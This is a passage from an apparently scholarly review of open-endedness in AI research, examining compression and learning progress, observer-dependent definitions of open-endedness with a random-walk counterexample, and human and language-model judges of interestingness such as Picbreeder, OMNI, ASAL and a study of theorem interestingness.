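The drive applies to any stream of data, but what can count as progress depends on the agent's particular learner, sensors and way of describing things.

Schmidhuber's own example is the digits of π. A very short program can compute all of them, but a learner that predicts each digit from the statistics of the previous ones will do no better than chance, so for that learner π is a noisy television. A learner that can search through programs might earn a huge reward from the same digits. Similarly, Oudeyer and colleagues note that a robot's bounce off a wall follows deterministic laws, but that the robot cannot observe enough about its body and the wall to predict it.

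Compression progress also depends on how description length is measured. Schmidhuber gives two versions, one that counts only the bits in the description and one that adds the logarithm of the time needed to reconstruct the data, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time. Suppose a new description is 10 bits shorter but takes 4,096 times as long to run. Its score is 10 under the first version but −2 under the second, because 4,096 is 2¹² and the extra time adds 12 to the measured length. An agent using the first version would pursue deep regularities that an agent using the second would avoid.

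Measuring learning progress also requires a time window. If the window is too short, random variation can look like progress. For example, if an agent attempts a task 200 times in each of two periods and its real success rate stays at 20 percent, the two measured rates will typically differ by about 4 percentage points. If the window is too long, the program detects a change too late to use it. Kanitscheider and colleagues prove that the best window depends on how noisy the measurements are and how sharply the learning curve bends. Both differ between tasks, but the team uses one setting for all of them.

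The claim that such a drive is useful everywhere also rests on Schmidhuber's assumption that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". The assumption is plausible for most agents, but by the no-free-lunch theorems it can't hold in every possible world.

### Learnable but trivial

An agent can also make progress on things that are not worth learning. After it learns to collect two pieces of wood, it can learn to collect three, then four. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) added many such variants to a game. An agent guided by learning progress alone learned 55 tasks, but only 9 of the 15 that the researchers considered interesting.

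This problem is worse for learners that generalize poorly. If an agent that can collect three pieces of wood can immediately collect four, the new task is already mastered and gives no reward. The variants distract the agent only if it has to learn each one partly from scratch, as current agents often do. The same is true of compression progress. For example, each wallpaper in an endless supply might have its own repeating tile and take 1,000 bits to store before the compressor discovers the repetition, but 100 bits afterward. A compressor that has to discover repetition anew for each wallpaper gets a reward of 900 bits every time and may never do anything else. One that has learned that wallpapers repeat stores the next one in 100 bits from the start and gets no reward.

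Better generalization therefore removes many trivial tasks without anyone labeling them as trivial. It does not remove tasks that are truly different from one another but equally pointless, such as memorizing the rules of thousands of unrelated card games. Each set of rules has its own regularities, so an agent earns bits by learning it, and nothing in either formula would make the agent value physics more.

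### Predicting progress in advance

The program can measure progress only after the agent has worked on a task. The first two rows of zeros in a table like the one for Minecraft may describe different tasks. One may be impossible and the other one step beyond the agent's ability, but they have the same score while both success rates are zero. This is why Kanitscheider and colleagues needed an exploration bonus to get their agent to the first success. Oudeyer and colleagues assume that a region will yield as much progress next time as last time.

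Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask when past progress is a good guide to future progress. They imagine searching for explanations of some data in order of complexity. Most of the time a more complex explanation merely memorizes a little more of the data and saves nothing overall. Occasionally it captures a real regularity, and the total length of explanation plus remaining data drops. They call the distance since the last drop the stagnation length, and prove that under two of the three priors they consider, the probability of another drop is roughly

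2^−(stagnation length)

Suppose the last gain came from an explanation of 30 bits, and a search through everything up to 40 bits has found nothing better. The stagnation length is 10, and the chance of any further gain is about 1 in 1,000. However, the exponent has an error term that can grow with the logarithm of the data's length. For 1,000 bits of data that logarithm is about 10, as large as the stagnation length, so the formula gives a trend but can't be used to calculate the odds after a short stagnation.

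The result suggests that an agent should return to whatever yielded a gain most recently, almost regardless of the gain's size. Suppose task A saved 60 bits three rounds ago and task B saved 5 bits in the last round. A program that adds up gains over the last five rounds would choose A, as would most existing methods, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule would choose B.

Predictions of further progress depend on a prior, an assumption about which data the agent is likely to meet. One prior treats the data as random typing. Another treats them as the output of a randomly typed program, which makes hidden regularities more common. If the shortest description so far is 100 bits longer than the most complex explanation already searched, the agent should expect about 2,500 times as much further progress under the second prior as under the first. Under a third prior, which favors data that programs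 can produce quickly, the agent should expect almost no further progress, however recent its last gain was.

The theory also assumes running times that no real computer could reach, so they tested the trend in three very small programming systems. They ran every program up to a certain length, about 2.5 billion programs, for up to 100,000 steps each. For outputs that several programs produced, they checked whether slower programs were shorter. As in the theory, the expected savings shrank as the time since the last gain grew. Under the third prior, the decline was milder than predicted, which makes recent progress a more useful guide than the theory implies.

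This is good evidence about the outputs of short programs. It doesn't show that a learning agent would do better by following the rule, since no agent in the study chose what to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that only recent progress matters in nature. They expect the entire history of progress to be a useful guide when studying weather or living things, where each discovery tends to uncover more puzzles, but they have no formal description of such a world.

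### A quantity to maximize

The objective is explicit in work on learning progress and compression progress. Oudeyer and colleagues write that learning progress "must be kept maximal", and Schmidhuber defines ideal curiosity as choosing the action that maximizes the expected sum of all future compression rewards. He also writes that his framework "specifies the objectives of a curious or creative system". Herrmann and Schmidhuber likewise describe learning progress as progress on a predefined objective function.

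If the data never change, the critic is right that compression progress hides a fixed objective. An agent that compresses 1,000 bits to 700, then 640, then 600 gets rewards of 300, 60 and 40. These add up to 400, the first length minus the last. Any other route from 1,000 to 600 would earn the same total, so maximizing progress is the same as finding the shortest description, which is an ordinary objective with an end state and an upper bound.

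This changes when the agent chooses its own data. Suppose it now records new data that takes 900 bits when it arrives, bringing its history to 1,500 bits, and later finds a rule that compresses the whole history to 1,100. It earns another 400, although its history is longer than it was before the new data arrived. Total reward is now the number of bits that all the data took on arrival, minus the number they take at the end. The agent scores well by finding data that it does not yet understand but soon will. Which data those are depends on what it already knows, and they stop producing reward once it has understood them.

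The drive is an objective in one sense, since the agent maximizes a quantity that someone defined before the run. But how it ranks experiences depends on what the agent has already experienced, whereas f always ranks positions in the maze the same way. We also could not predict from the formula alone what the agent will be doing after a million steps. In this respect the drive resembles the novelty score. Novelty search, however, requires someone to choose which measurements count as behavior, while with this drive that choice is built into the learner and its sensors, where it is harder to see.

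A drive for progress can also be deceptive. The robots of Oudeyer and colleagues maximize only the progress they expect from the next action. Suppose a skill requires 300 attempts before the first visible improvement but would then make dozens of others learnable. A robot that always chooses the fastest available progress will practice something easier, and may make less progress in total than one that kept practicing the slow skill. Schmidhuber's sum over all future rewards would include the later rewards from the slow skill, but the agent would have to foresee them, and the theoretically best method for doing so would take infinite computing time.

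A positive score also does not guarantee that the agent is learning anything new. Kanitscheider and colleagues tried a version of their curriculum that counted only improvements. When the agent got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often, and the agent forgot how to find items underground. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the curriculum detected progress on the underground items and sent the agent back to relearn them. The number of items the agent could obtain fell and recovered repeatedly, and each recovery counted as progress.

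## Definitions that depend on an observer

An agent that seeks compression progress looks for data that it does not yet understand but soon will. Hughes and colleagues use a similar pair of conditions to define open-endedness. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable to that observer. Unlike the agent, the observer is a learner outside the system that only watches it. Someone has to choose the observer, so a critic can suspect that this choice hides the objective.

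### Novelty and learnability

Number the system's outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. They might be robot controllers, game strategies or scientific papers. The observer predicts future outputs with a statistical model that it updates as it watches, and a loss function measures how wrong each prediction was. Let ℓ(t, T) be the loss on output T when the observer has seen only the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the system. The two conditions are:

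- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning now, every future output would eventually be followed by one that is harder for it to predict. Learnability means that each additional output the observer sees makes all future outputs easier for it to predict.

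An expected loss of T − t meets both conditions. After 10 outputs, the loss is 3 for output 13 and 10 for output 20, and it keeps growing for later outputs. After 12 outputs, the loss for output 20 has fallen to 8.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a noisy television to show why an open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. Once the observer has learned the distribution of the static, its average loss is the same for every future picture, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, each switch may be surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

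### A random walk qualifies

Suppose a system starts at 0 and at each step adds or subtracts 1 on the flip of a fair coin. The observer knows this and scores its predictions by squared error. Its best prediction of any future position is the last position it saw, because future steps average zero. Three steps ahead, the position will be off by 3 in a quarter of cases and by 1 in the rest, so the average squared error is 9 × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 3. In general, the error in predicting step T after seeing the steps up to t is T − t. This rises with T and falls as t increases, so the walk meets both conditions, although few people would call a running total of coin flips open-ended.

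Each flip stays in the total, so uncertainty builds up with distance, and every new position removes some of it. The television examples do not cover this case and the paper does not discuss it, but several passages in the appendices are relevant to whether the definition can exclude the walk.

To answer the worry that their definition is subjective, Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers may be those whose predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that favors explanations expressible as short programs. Such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. But once they had learned that the coin is fair, they would agree that the random walk is open-ended, since their loss would still grow the further ahead they predicted. The loss would grow even if measured in bits of surprise, because the position is uncertain by 1 bit one step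 ahead, 1.5 bits two steps ahead and about 1.8 bits three steps ahead.

They also consider a different learnability condition, which requires that the probability of a later prediction being no better than an earlier one stay below some δ. This excludes the walk if δ is a constant no greater than ½. Suppose the observer predicts the position two steps ahead, then sees one step and predicts again. Half the time the second step undoes the first, so the original prediction was right and the new one is off by 1. But a constant δ might also exclude systems that researchers want to include, such as their own informal example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers, because one paper can easily mislead a reader about the next.

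A third version of the definition counts the bits that the observer needs to describe an output, without averaging. The walk fails this version under an efficient code, because every output seen must shorten the description by at least one bit, and the thousandth position takes only about 10 bits to begin with. The system passes if each output is instead the complete record of flips so far, not the total. An observer who has seen t flips then needs exactly T − t more bits to describe record T, whatever the coin does. The record also passes the condition with δ, because the loss in bits always falls.

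The only remedy that rules out both systems is to subtract an estimate of the system's inherent randomness from the loss, which Hughes and colleagues suggest in a remark about curiosity. If the observer subtracts the randomness of all the flips still to come, the loss falls from T − t to zero. If it subtracts only the randomness of the latest flip, T − t − 1 remains and both systems still pass. Hughes and colleagues offer the subtraction as a practical aid because, they write, averaging already removes the effect of noise in principle. That is true of static, but in the walk the average error itself grows with T.

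Making the subtraction part of the definition would repair it, but an observer that knew the system's program would then have no loss left, so it would find nothing open-ended. Hughes and colleagues already accept results of this kind. By their account, an oracle that knew the perfect strategy for the board game Go would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, a program that improves by playing against itself.

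### Interestingness as a choice of loss

The definition never mentions interestingness, which Hughes and colleagues place in the loss function. The interesting parts of an output are therefore the features the observer has decided to learn about. In their example, a student may ignore a paper's font and study its method closely.

This gives them a reply to the random walk. An observer whose loss checks only whether each position is a whole number is never wrong about the walk and finds no novelty in it. They can say that no relevant observer cares about the exact position. But then the choice of loss, rather than the two conditions, excludes the walk.

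"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" acknowledges that the observer is a "free parameter of great importance". A mouse may find a system's aircraft designs novel but can't learn from them, while an alien engineer may find them learnable but not new. Of the three observers, only a human engineering student finds them both novel and learnable. Observers also have limited time and memory. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles stops finding them learnable after forgetting the earlier ones. A system can therefore be open-ended over one period but not over a longer one. AdA, for example, was open-ended for about a month.

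The definition places one constraint on the observer, who must fix the loss without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's outputs, invent its own, and use those to declare the system open-ended. This constraint is hard to check when designers judge their own work. For example, *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues that its own method satisfies the definition, but the people making that argument necessarily know the system.

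A critic can fairly call this a concession, because no system is open-ended in itself and someone has to decide beforehand which features count. The loss then plays much the same role as the behavior characterization in novelty search. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) acknowledges that the definition introduces subjectivity but adopts it anyway, partly because it helps to identify risks to the observer. Hughes and colleagues answer that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, since an experiment can measure how well people predict a system. That is correct, and it makes the verdict repeatable, but someone still has to choose the observer.

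### New tokens forever

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) propose a less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later produce a token that is new to that observer. A token can be anything, such as an organism, a policy or a goal, and the observer can be a person or an algorithm. The definition implies that the process produces infinitely many distinct tokens, because there is always another new one to come.

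They point out that trivial processes qualify as open-ended. One gives an agent the goals of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on without end. Another asks a robot to travel at speeds that approach its maximum, such as 9, 9.9 and 9.99 meters per second. Each speed is a different goal, so there are infinitely many, but an observer could not tell the later ones apart.

The table compares the two definitions on three number sequences. The first column assumes an observer who considers any different number new. The other two give the expected squared error under Hughes and colleagues' definition.

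| Sequence | New numbers forever? | Observer who predicts the last value seen | Observer who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … | Yes | (T − t)², open-ended | 0, not open-ended |
| Random walk | Yes | T − t, open-ended | T − t, open-ended |
| Independent random numbers from 0 to 1 | Yes | 1/6, not open-ended | 1/12, not open-ended |

Requiring learnability removes the independent random numbers, and an observer able to learn the rule removes counting. The walk survives throughout.

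Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude trivial cases. One is for observers to require that tokens be "substantially new" or "interestingly new", which leaves the observer to decide what counts as trivial. The other is to require that the process keep producing new spaces of goals as well as new goals, as when an agent that has been setting itself target speeds begins to set itself target melodies. But they admit that a process can also produce trivial new spaces, so the second requirement needs further conditions.

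Measuring open-endedness by their definition has the same difficulty. Since nobody can observe an agent forever, they propose plotting how many new goals it has found and extrapolating the curve. If the curve flattens toward a constant, the agent is not open-ended. But someone must first decide which goals are new.

### Measures that name no observer

Artificial life researchers have tried to measure open-endedness without an observer. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) use evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long a system's components persist. They sort systems into three classes, with absent, bounded or unbounded adaptive activity, based on the diversity of components, the activity of new ones and the average accumulated activity. Geb passed this kind of test.

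To separate adaptation from luck, experimenters usually pair each run with a shadow run that replaces selection with random choices. If a gene lasts 500 generations in the real run and genes in the shadow run last about 20, selection probably kept it. The statistics have an advantage over both observer-based definitions because a random walk contains no selection, so its shadow would look the same and no activity would remain after comparing the two.

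As Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues explain in *The MODES Toolbox*, the user still has to decide what counts as a component and how to filter out noise. Studies of artificial systems have usually counted genes or genotypes, while the study of the fossil record counted species. The fossil record also has no shadow run, so researchers assumed that any species successful enough to leave fossils had probably been adaptive. Saying that Geb and the fossil record both pass the test therefore compares different kinds of components, filtered in different ways.

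The statistics can also rise in a system where nothing happens. Suppose a population has three components, aged 1,000, 10 and 10 generations, for an average of 340. If the old one survives another 1,000 generations while others keep replacing the young ones, the average rises to about 673 only because one component persisted. Channon proposed using the median, which stays at 10 in this case, but it also rises if two of the three components persist.

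In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded evolutionary activity. He found this so underwhelming that he concluded there must be more to open-ended evolution than the activity statistics measured. His models are a counterexample to defining open-endedness by evolutionary activity, much as the random walk is to defining it by novelty and learnability.

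Dolson and colleagues respond by replacing the single verdict with separate scores for change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity. They regard open-endedness as a matter of degree, and they designed their metrics, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), to compare systems rather than certify them as open-ended. They also replace the shadow run with a simpler filter based on how long lineages persist. The user chooses the units, which can greatly affect the results. When Soros applied an early version to Chromaria, she sorted creatures into species by their color patterns and measured complexity by the number of elements in their neural networks. Sorting them by how they steered could have given a different count of new species.

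A more recent measure applies to models whose states change in discrete steps. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) defines a number Ω from the cycles of states that a system settles into, weighting the length of each cycle by how long the system stays in it. Ω is zero if the system always settles into the same cycle. Calculating Ω doesn't require a list of interesting features, but someone has to decide which states the model includes, and a living cell has no predefined set of states.

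These measures remove the observer's opinion from the calculation, but that opinion still affects the choices made in preparing the analysis. They are still an improvement, because other researchers can see those choices and rerun the analysis with different ones.

### Systems that leave their measures behind

Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system eventually moves outside the current model of its behavior, and so outside any measure that depends on that model. They studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which molecules and their parasites evolve against each other. According to a summary by Channon and colleagues, Stepney and Hickinbotham started with general measures, then developed others for the particular innovations they saw, and they argue that every study of open-endedness will have to do the same.

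Hughes and colleagues reject this objection and hold that measuring open-endedness is both possible and important. But to prevent cheating, they require the observer to fix the loss before seeing the system, which makes the objection harder to answer. The observer may leave out the feature in which the system later becomes inventive, and adding it afterwards would break the rule. The observer could avoid this problem by predicting every detail from the start, but then records of coin flips would also get credit.

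The same choice arises when the measure is complexity, as in a dispute between Arend Hintze and Tim Taylor. Hintze built a model in which agents start at the center of a grid and follow the left, right and forward moves written in their genomes. Each square is worth one point, split equally among the agents that cross it. The compressed length of the genomes grew exponentially, and so did the differences between genomes from separate runs. Hintze argued that the model met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Since its behavior was still unimpressive, he concluded that researchers need better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that open-endedness might then follow naturally.

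A weakness in his measures supports the first half of this conclusion. Both can rise without any improvement in what the agents do, because random strings of moves compress poorly and long random strings differ greatly from one another.

Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, disagrees with the second half. He argues that reaching a chosen level of complexity is a different goal from innovating indefinitely, since Tierra reached such a level early on and then stopped innovating. Taylor instead examines the mechanism of Hintze's model. The value of a path changes as the other agents change, but the scoring rule, the meaning of each gene and the method of reproduction stay as Hintze wrote them. The world also has no physics, so a gene for "left" can never come to mean anything else. The model can therefore explore its existing space of paths but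 cannot create a new space.

This diagnosis needs no measure of complexity, and it explains the unimpressive behavior better than Hintze's call for definitions does. It still depends partly on a choice of viewpoint, because whether a space is new depends on how someone described the old one. But anyone can read the program and check which rules the agents can change.

### Describing and steering

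Every definition or measure relies on something a person chose, whether a loss, a standard of newness, a unit or a model. A critic can therefore conclude that calling a system open-ended means that it keeps doing well by the chosen standard, so the observer supplies the fixed objective.

This claim is right about whether we call a system open-ended, but wrong about what the system does. Changing the observer after a run of Tierra might change whether we call the run open-ended, but the same programs would have evolved. By contrast, changing the list of measurements in novelty search changes which robots breed. The loss in Hughes and colleagues' definition resembles an objective because the observer fixes it beforehand and it determines which differences can count. But they require that the observer not intervene in the system, so the loss limits what the observer notices, not what the system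 makes.

*TerraLingua* (2026) deliberately separates the observer from the agents it observes. The observer is a language model that reads the logs of a simulated world afterwards and records the events it judges significant. The agents are also language models, but they never see these judgments and so cannot learn to match their behavior to them.

An observer's judgment stays separate from a system's objective only as long as nobody acts on it. Hughes and colleagues expect some systems to contain stand-in observers that guide them, and the loss of such an observer helps determine what the system does next. Researchers can also use an observer's loss from outside the system. If they build 50 worlds, keep the five that an observer rates most open-ended and design the next 50 from those, they are selecting worlds by the observer's loss, even if no world contains an objective of its own.

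Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility of searching for open-ended systems automatically. Such a search would have an explicit objective, and the random walk shows how it could go wrong. A program that generated systems and scored them on novelty and learnability would find running totals of coin flips long before anything like biological evolution, and a fixed observer using squared error would give those totals the maximum score.

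## People and language models as judges of what is interesting

A person would tire of running totals of coin flips within minutes, however high a formula scored them. Some researchers therefore let a judge of interestingness choose what to pursue, so that nobody has to write a formula for it. The judge may be a person or a model trained on people's writing and photographs. A critic can reply that the judge's own standard is the hidden objective.

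### Breeding pictures by taste

The website Picbreeder used visitors' choices instead of a score. It showed each visitor 15 pictures, and the visitor picked one or more they liked. To make the next 15, the program mutated and combined the small neural networks that had drawn the chosen pictures. Each network took a point's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returned the brightness at that point. A visitor could publish a picture for others to continue breeding from. Visitors bred a butterfly in 90 generations and a skull in 74, although most networks of this kind draw meaningless blobs.

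Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six Picbreeder pictures into explicit targets. They used the same encoding and algorithm (NEAT) that had produced the pictures, so the targets were known to be reachable. A fitness score, which measured how closely each candidate matched the target pixel by pixel, replaced the choices of Picbreeder visitors. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 candidates per generation for up to 30,000 generations.

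| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

Each run that failed to reproduce the skull tested 4.5 million pictures, while the skull's line of descent on Picbreeder took about 1,100. The score could guide a search when the problem was easy enough. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout for the simplest picture and left only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

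They attribute the failure to deception. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and a score for resembling a skull gives no credit for any of these. A more accurate measure of resemblance would rate these stepping stones even lower. This argument holds for resemblance, but a score that rewarded the stepping stones might have worked if anyone had known them beforehand.

The comparison is lopsided, however, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Nobody had asked Picbreeder's visitors for a skull, and the 1,100 pictures leave out the breeding that led elsewhere. Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch, and they report that visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a remote target is a bad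 guide to reaching it, but it doesn't show that taste works better when the target is chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley answer that the real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures.

Visitors to Picbreeder had a reason to keep a picture they liked, whatever it might lead to. Their taste also changed along the way, so a visitor who saw an egg turn into something like a teapot could start breeding teapots. But visitors shared some preferences, such as for symmetry and a likeness to familiar things, and these narrowed what the site produced. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, a 2026 replication of Picbreeder, replaces the visitors with models that process both pictures and text, and turns one such preference into an instruction in their prompt: "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". The prompt also sets a target of 64 percent color images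 in the final archive. It therefore fixes the kind of picture before the run, though not a particular picture.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, later reproduced the Picbreeder skull almost perfectly with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error. So a fixed objective can reach the skull with a better search method, although gradient descent worked only after they rearranged Picbreeder's evolved network into regular layers.

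Both networks draw the same skull, but symmetry appears early in the Picbreeder network, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and his coauthors suspect that training toward one fixed target tends to produce this disorder, but they do not argue that Picbreeder's search is superior. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective, since the Picbreeder network also grew from a tiny one and people chose its ancestors. The oversized networks of 2011 are a closer test because the algorithm was the same, but those runs lasted hundreds of times longer, which gave NEAT more time to add connections.

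### People who know the goal

People can also judge with a goal in mind. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, asked six people to evolve robots for Lehman and Stanley's mazes. A participant picked promising robots on a screen, then bred from them directly, started a short novelty search from them, or optimized them for closeness to the exit. Solving the hard maze this way took 7,481 robot trials on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone, and each solution needed only about 32 human choices.

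The participants could see the walls, so their advantage may have come simply from knowing the route. To test this, Woolley and Stanley ran an objective-based search that rewarded progress along the correct route. It needed 26,954 trials, so knowing the route explains little of the advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as needless loops in a robot's path.

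Woolley and Stanley asked participants for robots that reach the exit, and the participants chose accordingly, although Woolley and Stanley say that no explicit objective guided them. The participants could pursue that goal more flexibly than f allows, because a person can keep a robot that is far from the exit but looks promising. Similarly, in Hertzmann's account of Elvis, the band wanted a good song but could not have scored a half-finished one.

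### OMNI's language-model judge

Few people would want to judge thousands of tasks for a learning agent. OMNI uses a language model instead. Zhang and colleagues built it to avoid wasting learning progress on trivial variants of tasks. They argue that every formula for novelty, diversity or interestingness eventually fails because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, can produce endless superficial differences. People recognize what is interesting without a formula, and language models have learned from vast amounts of text in which people say what interests or bores them.

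The program first weights each task by the agent's learning progress on it. It then takes the task the agent does best, labels it interesting, and asks the language model which of the others would be boring for someone who can already do that one. It labels those boring and repeats the process with the best remaining task until every task has a label. Finally, it multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

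Suppose "collect 3 wood" has a weight of 0.6 because the agent is improving at it quickly, and "place table" and "make wood pickaxe" have weights of 0.2 each. Without the language model as judge, the agent spends 60 percent of its practice on wood. If the language model labels that task boring, its weight falls to 0.0006 and its share to about 0.15 percent, and the other two tasks each get about half the practice.

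Zhang and colleagues tested this on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. They labeled 15 of its 22 tasks interesting, leaving out those that concern survival. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with larger numbers, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks, which the program assumes the agent always fails. They ran each method ten times and counted a task as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20 percent.

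| How the program picks tasks | Tasks learned, of the 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10 percent |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52 percent |
| Learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78 percent |

Zhang and colleagues also wrote an oracle, a rule that gives full weight to their 15 tasks and a thousandth to everything else. The language model did almost as well as the oracle, but it was applying a rule that the designers had shown it. The Crafter prompt includes three worked examples in which an agent that can collect wood finds collecting two or three wood boring, and the designers scored the model against labels that follow the same rule.

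Two other results are more convincing. OMNI's agent learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 against 46, so practicing varied skills helped even on tasks the judge had set aside. The judge also handled distractors that the examples do not cover. When Zhang and colleagues added tasks that combined two others, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe, OMNI learned 11 interesting tasks, as many as the oracle and two more than learning progress alone. Synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", were harder. OMNI at first learned hardly more tasks overall than learning progress did (307 against 302), and it needed more information about the agent to widen the gap.

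In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, proposed tasks for an agent and wrote the code to check them. OMNI-EPIC later extended this approach to whole environments. The kitchen agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress and none when they were chosen at random. But the tasks in those two baselines were random combinations of up to ten conditions, and most were too hard to be worth trying, so almost any sensible source of tasks would have beaten them.

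OMNI's objective is written in its prompt. In the prompt for BabyAI, a second game, the agent's "ultimate goal" is to learn as many "interestingly different skills" as possible. The goal in the Crafter prompt is much the same, but without the word "interestingly". The goal is fixed before the run, but it specifies no end state and can't be used to rank anything until the language model decides which differences are interesting. A critic therefore has to examine the model as well as the prompt.

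### An image model as the observer

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life, which uses a model in place of a human observer to search for simulated worlds that keep looking new. The model, CLIP, learned from pictures and captions on the internet to turn any image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists. ASAL renders each simulation as a series of images and measures how similar each image is to the most similar earlier one. The simulation's score is the average of these similarities, and a lower score counts as more open-ended.

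ASAL scores a simulation by averaging each image's similarity to the most similar earlier image, and it ranks lower scores higher. Suppose a simulation produces three images. The second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.7 to the first and 0.95 to the second. The score is the average of 0.9 and 0.95, or 0.925. In another simulation, the second image has a similarity of 0.6 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.7 to its closest predecessor. The score is 0.65, so ASAL ranks this simulation higher. This is novelty search's formula with k = 1. The archive is the simulation's own earlier images, and the behavior characterization is CLIP's embedding of each image.

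They applied the score to a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The family has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, few enough to test them all. The Game of Life, famous for the variety it produces from simple rules, ranked in the top 5 percent. That is reassuring, but that group includes about 13,000 rules, so the score does not single out the Game of Life. They did not try this search in two other kinds of simulation, because novelty seemed hard to sustain there in early experiments.

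The ASAL paper states that its formula "outsources the subjectivity of measuring open-endedness" to the model that serves as the observer. The paper also tests how much the choice of model matters in the related task of finding a varied set of simulations. Another image model, DINOv2, gave results nearly as good as CLIP's, and both were clearly better than comparing raw pixels. This suggests that the standard is not specific to CLIP. But the comparison relied on judging the results by eye, and both models learned from large collections of images, so they could share the same blind spots.

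By the four questions, ASAL's search for open-ended worlds has an ordinary objective. Each simulation's score depends only on that simulation, so two worlds keep the same order however many others the search has already examined. When the search tries every rule by brute force, the program could print the full ranking. The strong charge, that open-ended search is ordinary optimization, is therefore true of this search, though not of the worlds themselves, whose cells follow their rules without any score. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which builds on ASAL, calls its criteria objectives. Another of ASAL's modes searches for worlds that match a written description, such as "a caterpillar", and nobody would call that search open-ended.

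### Comparing a judge with mathematicians

The case for a language-model judge depends on whether its judgments match what people value. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tests this in mathematics, mainly on Mathlib, the largest library of proofs written in the computer-checkable language Lean. He collects theorems that mathematicians have singled out, rather than asking them for ratings. These are theorems they have listed as main results in a file's documentation, included on curated lists such as "100 theorems", or given a name.

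The judge is an open language model from 2024 that had no training on these selections. It rates how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Gangloff compares it with a formula that weights measurable features, such as how long the proof is relative to the statement and how deep a chain of earlier results it depends on. Each figure in the table is the chance that a theorem mathematicians selected scores higher than an unselected one from the same subfield, so guessing would give 0.5.

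| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Measured features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model was also given the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and outperformed them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to familiarity with the results that textbooks and surveys treat as landmarks. To check whether the model merely remembered famous papers, he had it pick out the results that authors state in their introductions. It did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so memory of particular papers does not explain its success.

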